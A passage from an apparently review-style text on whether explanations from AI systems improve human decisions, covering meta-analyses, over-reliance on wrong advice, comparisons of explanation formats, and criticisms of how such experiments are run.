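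The theory fits these results, but the limits came from the same experiment, so this was not an independent test. The evidence of harm is also stronger than the evidence of benefit, because the decline would still be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing three kinds of position, but the improvement would not. Three earlier trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe had found no consistent effect. Still, Horacek feared only that too much detail would bore or confuse the reader, but here it seems to have made people worse at the task.

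In a more recent trial, a language model wrote the explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults into equal halves. If a share q of them is on one side, the information gained is

−q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

With six possible faults, a test that splits them three and three gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and five gives only 0.65 bits. The researchers used this measure to score people's choices on circuits and on two related problems, finding blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

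Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations from the language model and 42 read short ones by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the problems. Among the 56 people who had started well, those with the experts' explanations did clearly better on circuits than either other group. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and it involved few people.

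Three language models, two of which had helped write the generated explanations, had rated them higher than explanations written by experts for earlier experiments in which people did learn. The experts' explanations gave only the main rule, while the generated ones were longer and more elaborate. Current models may write better explanations than the early 2025 models in this trial, but a high rating from a language model would not establish that.

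### Decisions made with AI advice

In practice, people usually have the system's advice in front of them when they decide. The question is then what an explanation adds to the advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between categories:

| Comparison | Effect on correct decisions |
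|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| The same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

The effects are in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 lifts an average person above about 70 percent of people without help, while an effect of 0.09 lifts an average person above only 54 percent of people who had the advice alone. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the advice. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the effect of explanations falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

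In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies and instead compared people working with AI to whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did worse on average, and explanations did not change this. The two analyses are compatible. Suppose a person is right 65 percent of the time alone, 74 percent with an AI's advice, and 75 percent with explanations as well. If the AI alone is right 80 percent of the time, the explanations have helped slightly, but the pair is still worse than the AI.

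Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analyzed the 74 studies and found that only ten had conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better.

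Feedback would plausibly help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, which is useful only to people who have had a chance to notice the pattern. But no study in the collection gave feedback to only some of its participants, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. Explanations often just make people agree with advice more, when they should reduce both problems by helping people tell good advice from bad.

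In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8 percent of cases when they saw only the AI's overall recommendation. This rose to 63.9 percent with explanations, and to 66.9 percent when they also saw separate advice for each type of input. The increase came from people following the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, rather than from getting better at recognizing its mistakes.

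An invented example shows how this can raise the score. An AI gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases, and a user follows 70 percent of its advice at random. On average, she responds appropriately 62 times, following 56 correct recommendations and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If an explanation persuades her to follow 80 percent, still at random, the total rises to 68, but she now accepts 16 wrong recommendations instead of 14. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for cancer diagnoses.

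Fluent text seems especially risky. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which people with explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. Expertise gives some protection, but perhaps not against written reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on teaching decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0 percent of the time and volunteers 75.5 percent. When the suggestion came with written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

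Explanations can also reduce over-reliance if they make the advice easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. By this standard, a minimal conflict is a promising explanation, because a customer can see for herself that two wishes break a rule, whereas a SHAP value of 0.2 for income gives her nothing to check.

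*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two main approaches to reducing over-reliance on a system. One encourages people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them judge the system's reliability through explanations or statements of its certainty. The results so far suggest that an explanation should do some of both by pointing people to evidence they can examine.

### Few comparisons between kinds of system

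Almost no experiments compare explanations from different kinds of system on the same task. In Haag's analysis, the effect over advice alone was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences between them are not significant. Most of the studies used methods that explain a model after training, so they cannot show whether people would decide better with a rule trace or the path through a decision tree.

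Studies of individual kinds of system do not fill this gap, because they measured different outcomes. Ye and Johnson asked auditors which of an expert system's explanations they found acceptable. Most studies of Bayesian networks collected opinions, and the Sudoku experiment measured preferences.

The closest comparisons are between explanation formats. In 2021 Jasper van der Waa and colleagues gave people advice on insulin doses, explained with either rules or similar examples. The rules helped people understand the system slightly better, but neither format improved decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice. Haag also cites a study by Lukas-Valentin Herm on medical images, in which people did better with reasons for and against a diagnosis than with more detailed accounts of how the model worked. Neither study shows whether a decision tree or a neural network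 would lead to better decisions.

### Complaints about the experiments

Many researchers never test their explanation methods on people. Under 1 percent of papers on explainable AI include such tests, according to the title of a conference paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025).

Researchers who test explanations on people often use puzzles and online volunteers, who lose little by being wrong. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in their collection had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. A radiologist who uses the same program for a year has far more opportunity to learn which cases it gets wrong. Jessica Hullman and colleagues object that in many experiments even a perfectly rational person couldn't have worked out the right answer from the information provided, so those experiments can't show that people use explanations badly.

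Testing explanations on simulated users is cheaper than testing them on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the person with a trained program that does the task using the explanations. If the program succeeds, the explanations probably contain the information needed for the task. But according to the paper, complexity and a confusing screen don't hinder the program, so a person may still fail. Simulations are therefore more useful for ruling out bad explanations than for confirming that an explanation will help people.

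Asking people whether they have understood is even easier, but it is the least reliable method. Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test that required them to use it.

### Auditing and contesting

Defenders of explanations reply that explanations have purposes besides improving decisions. Haag notes that designers often have to provide them for transparency and accountability. An auditor may want to know whether a bank's model uses postal codes, and a customer the bank has refused may want to contest the result. The average effect of 0.09 measures whether explanations help people answer more questions correctly with a model's advice, so it is weak evidence about whether they help the auditor or the customer.

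This is a fair objection, but it calls for different tests rather than none. Researchers could plant a fault in a model or an error in an applicant's file and count how many people find it with and without an explanation. The experiment with wolves and snow came close by counting how many students mentioned the snow before and after seeing the explanations. Over-reliance matters here too, because an auditor who accepts a plausible reason too readily will miss the fault.

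Unlike most participants in these experiments, the customer knows facts that the system may have wrong. If the explanation lists two unpaid bills and she has paid one of them, she can spot the error and send the company her receipt without understanding the model.
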